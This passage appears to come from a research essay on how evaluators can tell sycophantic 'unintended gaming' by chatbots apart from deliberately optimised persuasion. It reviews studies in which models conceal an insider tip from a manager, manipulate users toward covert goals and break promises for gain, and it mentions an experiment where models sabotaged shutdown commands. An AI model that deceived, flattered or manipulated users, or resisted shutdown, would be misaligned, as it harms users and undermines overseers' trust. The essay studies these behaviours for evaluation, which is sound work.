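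Real conversations suggest that harmful influence can even earn higher ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that chats the researchers had flagged for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average chat. Chats that appeared to have already distorted a user's beliefs also scored above average, but those that appeared to have distorted value judgments or actions scored well below it. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, so flattery or an easy topic could account for part of the difference.

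Sabour and colleagues' participants rated the persuaders slightly lower. In purchase decisions, 86.8 per cent found the version with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. Those ratings would have given a developer a faint warning about the persuader. With sycophancy, the ratings might improve instead, and training on them would then make the model more sycophantic. This seems the best reason to treat approval-driven gaming as a serious harm even when its effect on each user is small.

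The absence of an aim to persuade also affects who can be held responsible. When a system is built to persuade, someone chose that aim and can withdraw it. A default slant may come from a combination of training text, raters and a deployer's instructions, and the people responsible for each can plausibly blame the others. Advertisers have to disclose sponsorship and answer for false claims, but Sabour and colleagues note that people often dismiss a chatbot's fabrications as technical errors. The harm may therefore continue for longer when there is no motive behind it.

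### When is the influence no harm at all?

Influence can do people good, as teaching can. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot had instructions to persuade, but anyone who trusts the economists would say it helped the people it persuaded. Unintended influence can also be good, for example when a plain explanation of a tax convinces somebody to support it.

One test of harm in purchases is whether people stand by their choice once they know what influenced it. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar and found no significant difference between the conditions in how many kept the book. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping it fell by about 5 percentage points where the chatbot had persuaded people and by 3.2 points where it had only placed books first, but most people who had kept their book still did. The persuasion was covert and deliberate,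 but it did little measurable damage, perhaps because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, whereas a seller would pick the ones with the best margins.

Political questions are harder because people disagree about which way opinion should move. Hewitt and colleagues propose judging chatbots against deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answer a survey, receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. People who disagree about tax might still agree that this is a legitimate way to change one's mind.

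*DeliberationBench* took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. It asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, three-quarters of them about a topic from the polls and the rest about travel. Its only instruction to the models discussing policy was to keep their name and maker secret, so the study is close to a test of default behaviour.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations. The relationship was statistically significant for both the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and the proposals about how chatbots should behave (*p* = 0.01), and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. These models therefore seem to influence people at least partly in the way informed discussion does.

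Individual views on the political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10, but this can't be compared directly with the 9.4 points out of 100 in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The 0.94 includes movement in either direction, even random changes between two answers, while the 9.4 is a net shift towards the chatbot's side compared with a control group. Hewitt and colleagues describe their models' effects as modest compared with those of models instructed to persuade.

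The benchmark is incomplete as a standard because correlation doesn't detect a push that is equal across all proposals. Suppose support for three proposals changed by −0.4, 0 and +0.4 in a deliberative poll, and by +0.1, +0.5 and +0.9 after people talked to a chatbot. The correlation is perfect, although the chatbot pushed people towards approving everything and reversed the direction of the change on one proposal. An evaluator would need to compare the actual shifts as well as their pattern.

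More fundamentally, the benchmark measures the opinions people end up with, but a deliberative poll gets its legitimacy from how people reach them. A chatbot would pass if it flattered people into the poll's conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if it gave people better evidence than the briefing materials did. They also concede that no organiser can choose those materials neutrally, and that the ideal of deliberation behind the polls belongs to Western liberal democracy. For these reasons, they advise against training models to match the polls.

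Deliberation and chatbot conversations affected the spread of opinions differently, which is a reason to doubt that the two processes are alike. Deliberation brought people's opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. The chatbots left that gap about the same, and individual opinions spread out slightly, although the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible, since people with opposing views are less prone to it than a chatbot, but they did not test this. The result also somewhat eases the worry that default models make everyone think alike, because average opinion can move in one direction while individual opinions spread out.

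Even if a chatbot changes opinions as deliberation would, its effects on behaviour might not be harmless. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a persuasive AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated across the study's conditions. A chatbot could therefore pass a benchmark that measures only opinions despite having changed what people do.

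## What can an evaluator conclude from outputs alone?

The researchers who compared these harms knew which chatbots had an agenda because they had written the instructions. An outside evaluator usually has only a log of questions and answers. Suppose 100 people taking lisinopril asked about ibuprofen, and the chatbot wrongly told 60 of them that the combination was safe. A model trained by RLHF with raters who couldn't check drug interactions could produce this log, and so could a model trained to sell ibuprofen.

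Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the log should change the evaluator's mind:

odds of sales training after reading the log = odds before × P(log | sales training) / P(log | approval training)

If both kinds of training lead to a yes equally often, the evaluator can't tell them apart from the log, however long it is. If the evaluator expects 60 yeses in a hundred from a sales-trained model and 50 from an approval-trained one, a log with 60 yeses in a hundred is about 7.5 times as likely under sales training. But those expected rates have to come from outside the log, and raters who liked plain answers slightly more might have produced 60 yeses too.

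The same point holds more generally in causal inference. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes three levels of causal knowledge: what happens when nobody interferes (observational), what would happen if somebody changed something (interventional), and what would have happened in a particular case if things had been different (counterfactual). Knowledge at a higher level determines the levels below it, but the reverse rarely holds. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the higher levels.

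Functional intent concerns what a system would do if someone intervened to guarantee its effect on people, but a log only records what the system did without that intervention. Some customers in the log may mention that they have already bought their ibuprofen, and the answers they got are a useful clue. But those customers may also word their questions differently, which could by itself change the answers.

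Even an evaluator who knew what a system does in every situation could not infer its goal from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of pursuing it, and prove that more than one combination of the two fits the same behaviour. A chatbot that reliably gives bad advice about medicines could be good at misleading people or bad at informing them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which, so the evaluator also has to assume something, such as how competent the system is. Functional intent is easier to investigate than a goal in this sense because an experiment can test for it.

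### A liar made of coins

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to determine whether it will trade on insider information and another to determine whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system outputs that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit even though the system did not select silence for its effect on the user.

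A long log would expose these coins, because the system would be as likely to deny a trade it hadn't made as one it had. But someone could replace the coins with a four-sided die weighted to match a real deceiver's record, and the system's log would then look the same as the deceiver's.

Shkolnikov names four mistakes that evaluators make when they infer a mechanism from outputs:

- Deferred commitment: they treat a later report of a choice or reason as proof that it existed earlier. A chatbot says it approved ibuprofen to reassure the patient, but it composed that reason only when someone asked.
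- Selection misattribution: they assume that the model preferred the answer it gave. The model gave the correct "no" a probability of 80 per cent, and random sampling picked "yes".
- Utility misattribution: they assume that a model which prefers a false answer prefers it because it misleads. The model favours "yes" because it learned from outdated leaflets.
- Emergence misattribution: they credit the model with inventing a deceptive strategy. The chatbot hides a side effect because the pharmacy's instructions told it to.

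Shkolnikov tested for these mistakes with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a guessing game, the models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state and could not have stored a different choice each time. Yet when the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the instructions, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. The models could therefore keep a secret choice, but reporting one did not show that they had been keeping it. They also gave reasons for choices produced by random sampling, so asking a chatbot about its motives is a poor way to discover them.

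To study selection, Shkolnikov gave the models a 20-line equipment log and yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Before each answer, Shkolnikov measured the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". A random selector outside the model then picked the answer. It returned the false one about 53 per cent of the time, although the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability in most cases.

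The 53 per cent is about what a coin toss between a true and a false answer should give, so it isn't evidence about language models. It does show that a transcript can contain many false statements even when the process that selected them had no access to the truth and nothing to gain. The models' own sampling caused fewer errors. The usual settings left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false.

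An evaluator can reduce this problem by repeating the question. If a model gives a false answer one time in five, there is only about a 6 per cent chance that most of five answers will be false. But repeating the question won't show why a model has a stable preference for the false answer, because outdated leaflets and a sales target would both produce the same answer every time.

A preference for misleading people should show up mainly where misleading them is advantageous. Shkolnikov found some evidence of this, since both models leaned further towards concealing an insider tip when the recipient did not already know about it. The results fitted the idea less well when the models were told to play a trader who maximises returns, which increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains. However, the models had often failed checks on whether they understood the payoffs in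 those conditions, so they may not have realised that concealment would forfeit the gains.

The trading scenario comes from a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager without being told to lie. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform. In the new version, some prompts gave the models a reason to hide the tip, and others also told them to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding that tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. An increase is to be expected when the prompt tells models how to conceal the tip, and Shkolnikov accepts that they may also be able to devise such tactics themselves.

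Shkolnikov wants evidence that a model has an objective of its own before crediting it with agency. That standard may be impossible to meet, because everything a model does comes from its training, its prompt or chance. To identify unintended gaming, an evaluator only needs to know whether a misleading strategy came from a deployer's instructions, from raters or from the training text. Conversation logs often leave out the instructions and never include the raters.

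### Counting manipulative cues

Evaluators commonly look for manipulation by counting the replies that contain a technique from a list, as Poungpeth and colleagues did for persuasion. The count depends heavily on the list, and theirs was so broad that nearly every ordinary reply matched it.

Google DeepMind used a narrower list of manipulative techniques to study its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) counted appeals to guilt and fear, maligning other groups, pressure to conform, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception or the sources around them. It also measured the effects on people who talked to the model, which allowed a comparison between propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) and efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change).

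The study involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Depending on the domain, they considered a public policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated their view again. They could then act on that view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

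A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini for at least five turns, and in every conversation the model had a covert goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy. One version had instructions to use manipulative cues to pursue the goal. The other had no such instructions and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The table gives the share of people who switched to the promoted side after starting on the opposite one.

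| Domain | Information cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and instructions to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations, where 30.3 per cent of replies contained a cue when the model was told to use them and 8.8 per cent did when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes for that domain, which included petition signing and donations.

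In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate made the model more effective on three of the eight outcomes. Nobody knows how many cues it used there, so the finding that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy rests mainly on the policy conversations. People tended to move less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources. The model may have turned to guilt when a person was already resisting, in which case the appeal would be a result of the failure to persuade.

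Results also varied by country. Participants in India were more willing than those in the UK and US to commit to some action on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. An evaluator who tested only Americans, or only beliefs, would have missed this difference.

Both versions of the chatbot had a persuasive goal, so neither is a case of unintended gaming. Akbulut and colleagues describe the version without instructions to manipulate as closer to the model's "intrinsic propensity", but its rate of 8.8 per cent was still measured with a persuasive goal. A better comparison comes from additional conversations with simulated users, in some of which the model was told only to help the user decide. There it used manipulative cues in 1.9 per cent of replies, compared with 22.3 per cent when it had a covert goal and 64.5 per cent when it had a goal and instructions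 to manipulate.

The 1.9 per cent is so low that labelling errors could account for all of it. The model that labelled the replies was right on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but only 57 per cent of difficult ones. People had trouble with the difficult ones too, and experts and laypeople agreed no more often than chance. Part of the problem is that judging some cues depends on knowing the facts. For example, a chatbot that tells a patient to distrust a neighbour's advice about ibuprofen casts doubt on a source, but the advice may be wrong.

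A low count would not rule out unintended gaming by a chatbot, because the list leaves out flattery, needless length, an unduly confident tone and invented statistics, which training on approval tends to reward. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model misled its judges without frightening them or making them feel guilty.

Other detectors of manipulation are no better at predicting how people are affected. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most conversations, the model followed a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign. The researchers scored the conversations with methods from four earlier projects. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation (−0.05 to 0.04) with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

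Language models did better when they predicted each person's new belief from the conversation and the starting belief. The changes they predicted correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. That may partly reflect the starting belief alone, since a person who begins at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up. Still, the text seems to contain some information about its effect that lists of techniques miss.

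### What outputs can establish

An evaluator can learn a good deal without knowing why a model behaves as it does. A pharmacist can go through the log and count the wrong answers. To find out whether those answers mislead people, the evaluator can show the answers to readers who have the time and sources that patients normally have, and measure the false positive rate. The evaluator can also identify the cues responsible by varying the wording while keeping the advice the same, as Steyvers and colleagues did with length and certainty. Because this experiment tests readers, it works equally well whether the text came from a model trained to persuade, a sycophantic model or a random process.

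Rare harms are easier to miss. If only 2 per cent of users bring out a model's harmful behaviour, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a random sample of 100 users has about a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Even if it included two, they would barely change the average. The evaluator needs to know which users to look for, and may not be able to tell from the outputs.

### Is behaviour enough?

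Park, Goldstein and colleagues argue in *AI Deception* (2023) that evaluators can identify deception without settling what a model believes or wants. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. One example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy and tried to make honest. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The definition also covers sycophancy and the repetition of common misconceptions, so it includes much unintended gaming.

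Their main reason is the practical one that false beliefs do damage while philosophers are still arguing about machine minds. They add that this argument need not be settled first. Whether researchers think language models play roles or only predict words, they still have to distinguish outputs that leave people with true beliefs from those that leave them with false ones.

However, an evaluator can't apply this definition to a log alone. Whether a system pursues "some outcome other than the truth" depends on what its training or instructions rewarded, and Park and colleagues appeal to training to explain their examples. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), has a similar difficulty. It draws on the study of animal signals to define deception as causing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the deceiver. For example, a harmless hoverfly has the stripes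 of a wasp because birds tend to spare flies that look dangerous, and biologists can call this deceptive without asking what the fly intends. Approval training works in much the same way when it preserves a confident tone because raters liked it. But a transcript doesn't show which answers the raters rejected, so an evaluator can't tell from it alone whether a confident tone was preserved for that reason.

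Shkolnikov accepts the behavioural definition for classifying risks but considers it too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) predicts that a model that deceives strategically should internally represent what its listener believes and what the model gains by misleading them, whereas a model that has learned a misleading habit need not. Evaluators looking for such differences should avoid reading too much into a striking transcript. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares claims that AI systems scheme with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language, and recommends relying less on anecdotes and using proper control conditions.

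A chatbot's behaviour may be enough to decide whether to warn patients, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what the chatbot will do when circumstances change. Suppose two chatbots each give wrong advice about ibuprofen to 8 per cent of patients, one because its training text included outdated leaflets and the other because a pharmacy chain told it to sell the drug. If the chain starts promoting a herbal remedy instead, the second chatbot's errors will probably shift to questions about the remedy, while the first will keep making the same mistakes about ibuprofen. An evaluator who knew only the error rates could not have known which chatbot to test again.

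## Which tests can tell unintended gaming from optimised persuasion?

In 1904, people in Berlin watched a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, read and work out the day of the week for a given date. His owner, Mr von Osten, believed he had taught the horse all this, and some other people could get right answers from Hans too. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he found the real explanation by controlling what the questioner knew, without examining anything inside the horse.

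Pfungst showed Hans numbered cards. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98 per cent of 42 tests. When nobody present could see the card, Hans was right in 8 per cent of 49. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 sums out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew the answer.

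Blinders then showed how the answer reached the horse. Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he certainly could not. Pfungst noticed that von Osten bent forward very slightly after asking a question and jerked his head up when Hans reached the right number. Von Osten did this involuntarily, but Pfungst could do it on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until 20, and Hans tapped 20. (*Lessons from a Chimp* gives the cue as the trainer's breath, but Pfungst found that breathing made no difference.)

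The first attempts at blinding were less successful. Von Osten supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round them. Hans answered 72 per cent of those correctly. If they had been counted as blind tests, Hans would have seemed to be right about half the time without seeing the questioner. In another series he named the right weekday for 4 dates out of 14, apparently because his keeper stood nearby and knew the answers.

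An evaluator can test a chatbot in a similar way, by changing one fact in the prompt and comparing the answers. The table shows the results to expect for each possible reason the chatbot tells people on lisinopril that ibuprofen is safe.

| What the evaluator changes | Design effect | Approval-driven gaming | Optimised persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer already knows the kidney risk | No change | Change possible | Fewer false assurances |
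| The listener ignores everything but facts | Influence falls | Influence falls | Influence may fall |
| The customer seems lonely or gullible | Little change | More flattery | More pressure to buy |
| The pharmacy now loses money on each packet | No change | No change | Advice turns against ibuprofen |
| An editor removes the style and new readers rate the answers | Approval falls | Approval falls | Approval may fall |
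| The evaluator tests the version from before approval training | Same fault | Fault weaker or absent | Depends on when the model got its aim |

These tests show what the chatbot's answers depend on. The evaluator has to infer from the results whether anyone gave the chatbot the aim of changing minds, and each result has other possible explanations.

### A listener who already knows

A chatbot that misleads people to change what they believe has little reason to mislead somebody who already knows the truth. Shkolnikov tested this in the insider-trading scenario, where a manager, Amy, asked the trading system (Gemma or Qwen) whether it had known about a merger beforehand. In one version of the prompt, Amy knew only what was in the system's report. In the other, she had already seen the tip about the merger. The prompt also said that the trade's profits would stand whatever the report contained,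 so concealing the tip had no financial benefit.

On average, the models' preference for concealing the tip was higher when Amy did not know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. But the size of the difference depended on which answer concealed the tip. When it was "no", as with "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?", the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When it was "yes", as with a question about whether the merger had been unknown to the system until the announcement, the difference was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

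One possible reason is that telling the models that Amy had no information made them more inclined to say "no" to anything. That would increase the difference for the first kind of question and reduce it for the second. If the inclination were equally strong for both kinds, it would cancel out in the average, leaving a real effect of Amy's knowledge. But for Qwen, an effect of 1 point under one wording is weak evidence.

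The prompt in which Amy knew about the tip also repeated that the system had heard about the merger early. This reminder may have made the models more likely to admit it, regardless of what Amy believed. Shkolnikov ran a more carefully worded follow-up that varied what records Amy held and whether she would read the report at all. It was inconclusive, partly because the models did not register the partial-records condition as intended. Changing the prompt clearly affected the models' preferences, but it remains uncertain whether Amy's beliefs were the reason.

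Shkolnikov measured these preferences from the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no". An evaluator who sees only outputs has to estimate those probabilities by asking the same question many times. With 100 answers to each version of the prompt, chance can easily produce a difference of up to about 14 points, so this method would detect Gemma's 33-point difference but could miss Qwen's 13-point difference. With 400 answers to each version, the margin falls to about 7 points.

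Sampling settings can hide even a large effect. If a chatbot always prints its most probable answer, a rise in its preference for concealment from 30 to 43 per cent would change none of its answers, but a rise from 40 to 53 per cent would change all of them. Shkolnikov's equipment-log experiment showed that ordinary settings can also remove the less probable answer altogether.

In the ibuprofen version of this test, a customer who says he knows about the kidney risk also informs a chatbot that learned from bad leaflets, and gives a sycophantic one something to agree with. Both would then give better answers, even if neither had aimed to mislead. The evaluator should therefore include the kidney risk in the chatbot's instructions every time and change only whether the customer knows about it. A chatbot that still gives more false assurances to the customer who doesn't know probably has functional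 intent, which it could have acquired either from raters or from a sales target.

### A listener who cannot be charmed

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could persuade a listener who responds only to relevant facts. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. In their game, a persuader had to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, which differed in their effects on things such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The listener lacked four of the nine relevant facts. If the persuader supplied the right two, the listener would switch to the persuader's proposal, but if it supplied all four, the listener would prefer a different one.

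In the first experiment, the listener was a program with fixed values. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information, and appeals to emotion or authority had no effect on it. The persuader could see what the listener knew and valued in half the games and had to ask in the rest. Later experiments replaced the program with people, who either role-played assigned values or used their own. The persuaders were human volunteers and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows how often they succeeded.

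| Listener | o3, listener's mind hidden | People, mind hidden | o3, mind revealed | People, mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance (set at 10 per cent for that experiment). It shared more than twice as many facts per game as human persuaders (5.3 against 2.5) and asked fewer questions. Sharing more facts and asking fewer questions worked with human listeners. However, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the listener's knowledge and wants were revealed, and the 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games.

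The instructions told o3 to persuade, so this was optimised persuasion by definition, and the 6 per cent does not show that o3 wasn't trying. A persuader can have an aim and still depend on methods that work only on people. The opposite result would be more informative, because habit would not easily explain why a model questioned the program carefully and then disclosed exactly the right two facts.

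The failure may also have had little to do with understanding minds. Moore and colleagues mention weak multi-step planning and an unusually uncooperative listener as other possible explanations. Newer models may also do better. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce particular beliefs in simulated characters without talking to them, for example by sending someone out of a room before moving an object. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. The task stated which beliefs to produce, so it did not test whether GPT-5 would find out what a reluctant listener already thought.

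### The same answer without its style

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the rational program would have chosen if given the same facts as the human listeners. When the listeners had assigned values and their minds were hidden, o3 persuaded 51 per cent of them, but the facts alone would have persuaded the program 2 per cent of the time.

Part of this gap comes from how the program handled ties, so the gap does not measure the effect of rhetoric alone. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its original choice, while people could switch to the one the persuader wanted without losing anything. Judged by their assigned values, people never did worse than the program would have done, and in 19 per cent of games they did better. So the listeners had responded to something other than the facts without being harmed by it. The gap was also wide for human persuaders, who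 succeeded 34 per cent of the time with people and would have succeeded 2 per cent of the time with the program.

An evaluator can do something similar with an ordinary chatbot's answers. An editor rewrites each answer as a plain list of claims, keeping length and tone the same across all the lists, and new readers judge the originals and the rewrites. If readers accept far fewer wrong answers in the rewrites but about as many right ones, the style was misleading them. The evaluator would then know which remedy might protect readers, but not why the chatbot writes that way.

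The rewriting can itself distort the result. An editor who deletes a well-placed "probably" removes information that readers need. If the editor is another language model, it may add its own slant, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found when models edited human posts. Skilled persuasion can also survive the rewriting if it relies on true facts chosen to favour one side. For example, a list of ibuprofen's benefits that omits the risk to the kidneys would still look neutral.

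### Does the advice follow the weakness or the money?

A chatbot trained on approval might press harder on a customer who says he is lonely, just as one optimised to persuade might. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot trained on approval learned to single out vulnerable users. Finding that a chatbot exploits weakness therefore doesn't show whether someone gave it that aim.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by varying both the customer's weakness and the commercial goal. The chatbot talks to a lonely customer and a confident one, first while the pharmacy is promoting ibuprofen and then while it is promoting a heat pad. A chatbot pursuing the sale should push the lonely customer towards whichever product is being promoted. One that has only learned to please should flatter him equally during both promotions and approve of whatever he already wants to buy. *The Customer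 Never Sees the Goal* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not measured whether a model given a goal by a third party targets a weakness the user has disclosed.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) suggests that sycophancy tests also vary the user's confidence, status and emotional urgency, hints of reward or punishment, and repeated disagreement. The evaluator then records whether the chatbot corrects a false claim, softens the correction, avoids it or gradually adopts the claim. Evaluators should score the advice separately from the tone, since a good pharmacist speaks more gently to a frightened customer but gives the same warning about the risk ibuprofen poses to the kidneys.

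Reversing the payoff seems the most direct test. If the pharmacy starts losing money on every packet of ibuprofen, a chatbot that recommends it for the money should stop. Shkolnikov's profit-maximising trader did not behave this way. The instruction to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits, and still raised it by 3 when concealment forfeited them (9 and 4 for Qwen). However, the models may not have understood which answer was more profitable.

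This kind of misunderstanding has misled researchers before. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on humanlike failures in AI, discusses an experiment in which models sabotaged commands to shut them down. The sabotage suggested a drive for self-preservation, but other researchers later traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

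The evaluator may also reverse a payoff that the model does not respond to. In another version of the trading scenario, Shkolnikov told the models that the trader was fictional and that they would receive a separate score for the experiment. Changing the score shifted Gemma's preference for concealment by about 6 points, while changing the trader's profits shifted it by about 1. For Qwen, the shifts were 11 and 3. This comparison was exploratory, and a point of score is hard to compare with a trading profit, but an evaluator who had changed only the trader's profits would have seen almost no effect.

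A model can respond clearly to a payoff without planning to mislead anyone. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied games in which models publicly announced a move and then chose one. Most of the models broke their promises for gain without recognising that they were doing so. Similarly, a pharmacy chatbot could switch from recommending ibuprofen to recommending heat pads because its instructions mention a profit margin, even if nothing in its processing concerns what the customer believes.

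If a chatbot doesn't respond to a changed payoff, the result is just as ambiguous. A chatbot following an instruction to sell can adjust when the instruction changes. But if the pharmacy trained the model on sales, it may keep recommending ibuprofen even after being told in the prompt that each packet now loses money, because the training that rewarded this habit is over. The payoff test is therefore much better at detecting instructions than at detecting the effects of past training.

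### Before and after approval training

An evaluator with access to two versions of a model can ask both the same questions. If false assurance is common in the later version and rare in the earlier one, a change made between the two versions caused it. Wen and colleagues made this comparison and found that people accepted more of the model's wrong answers after RLHF.

However, any further training can disturb a model, even if the content is harmless. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music, after which 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers to unrelated questions counted as misaligned. They trained another copy on ordinary, correct answers that happened to involve excrement, such as advice on manure, and the rate was 4.52 per cent. Other researchers reported a similar rate after training a model on deliberately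 bad code.

A developer who wants to attribute a change to raters' approval therefore needs a comparison model trained for the same amount of time on the same prompts, but with the ratings shuffled. If its answers also become overconfident, the raters' preferences were not the cause. Another copy, trained on ratings from people who can check drug interactions, would show whether better-informed raters remove the overconfidence. Few people outside the developer can arrange such training.

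Evaluators must also score both versions the same way. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes in several ways, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which model judged them and how borderline scores were treated. An evaluator who used one judge for the earlier version and another for the later version could find a large change where there was none.

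### How far one result should move an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone instructed the ibuprofen chatbot to sell and an 80 per cent chance that it learned from raters to give a plain yes, so the odds of a sales instruction are 1 to 4. The evaluator asks about ibuprofen many times, with the customer about to buy it in half the conversations and already owning it in the rest. The rate of false assurances is more than 20 percentage points lower when the customer already owns it.

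To interpret this, the evaluator needs to know how often each kind of chatbot shows such a drop. Researchers can estimate this by building chatbots with known histories and testing them. Suppose 80 per cent of the instructed sellers show it and 10 per cent of the approval-trained chatbots do. The result is then eight times as likely if the chatbot had a sales instruction:

odds after the test = (1/4) × (0.8/0.1) = 2

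The drop raises the probability of a sales instruction from 20 per cent to 67 per cent. Had there been no drop, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2/0.9, and the probability would have fallen to about 5 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. Customers who already own ibuprofen may sound more relaxed in the evaluator's prompts, and approval-trained chatbots may respond more candidly to that tone. If 40 per cent of these chatbots showed the drop for this reason, the result would be only twice as likely under a sales instruction, and the probability of such an instruction would rise to just 33 per cent. The large effects of wording in Shkolnikov's experiment suggest this is a realistic worry.

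A second test can help if its errors have different causes from the first's. Suppose the evaluator changes the product that the pharmacy promotes and the chatbot's advice changes to match, a result that is also eight times as likely with a sales instruction as without one. The odds that there is a sales instruction rise from 2:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94 per cent. But repeating the original test with the same flawed wording would add much less evidence than multiplying the odds again would suggest, because the same relaxed tone could produce the same drop each time.

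There may also be more than two explanations. Comparing two hypotheses shows which fits better, but both could be wrong. The chatbot, for example, might have learned from pharmacy websites, which tend to recommend products to people who have not yet bought them. *Lessons from a Chimp* recounts how the psychologist Herb Terrace came to doubt that Nim, a chimpanzee, was using language. He recorded every interaction and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. He also asked whether Nim was signing more or less at random until he got food or tickles. Others had been impressed by apes' signing without writing down a more mundane explanation to compare with the idea that the apes were using language.

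### Training records and written reasoning

Records can show whether a system was optimised to persuade when its behaviour leaves this unclear. The pharmacy's instructions to its chatbot show whether it was told to sell. Rating guidelines and rejected answers show whether raters marked down hesitant answers. If engineers compared several versions, their notes may show that they kept the one with the best sales figures, even though nobody wrote down persuasion as a goal.

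Training records show what was rewarded, but a model can learn something else, as happened with the CoinRun agent, which ignored the coin it had been rewarded for reaching. Evaluators should therefore check test results and training records against each other. If the records show only a reward for accurate advice but the chatbot's recommendations favour the pharmacy's higher-margin products, the evaluator should look for a missing record or an undisclosed prompt.

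Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three frontier models in six kinds of game and had them write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. Models had already stated most departures from their announcements in the private plan, including more than 90 per cent of those in the conditions with most deception. An evaluator who saw only the announcement and the action could not have told a planned lie from a change of mind.

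The rate also varied from 0 to 98.6 per cent between games for the same model, so a clean plan in one setting is poor evidence about another. A written plan also may not be what produces the answer. The evaluator can check this by editing the plan and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Why a lie detector may detect the wrong thing

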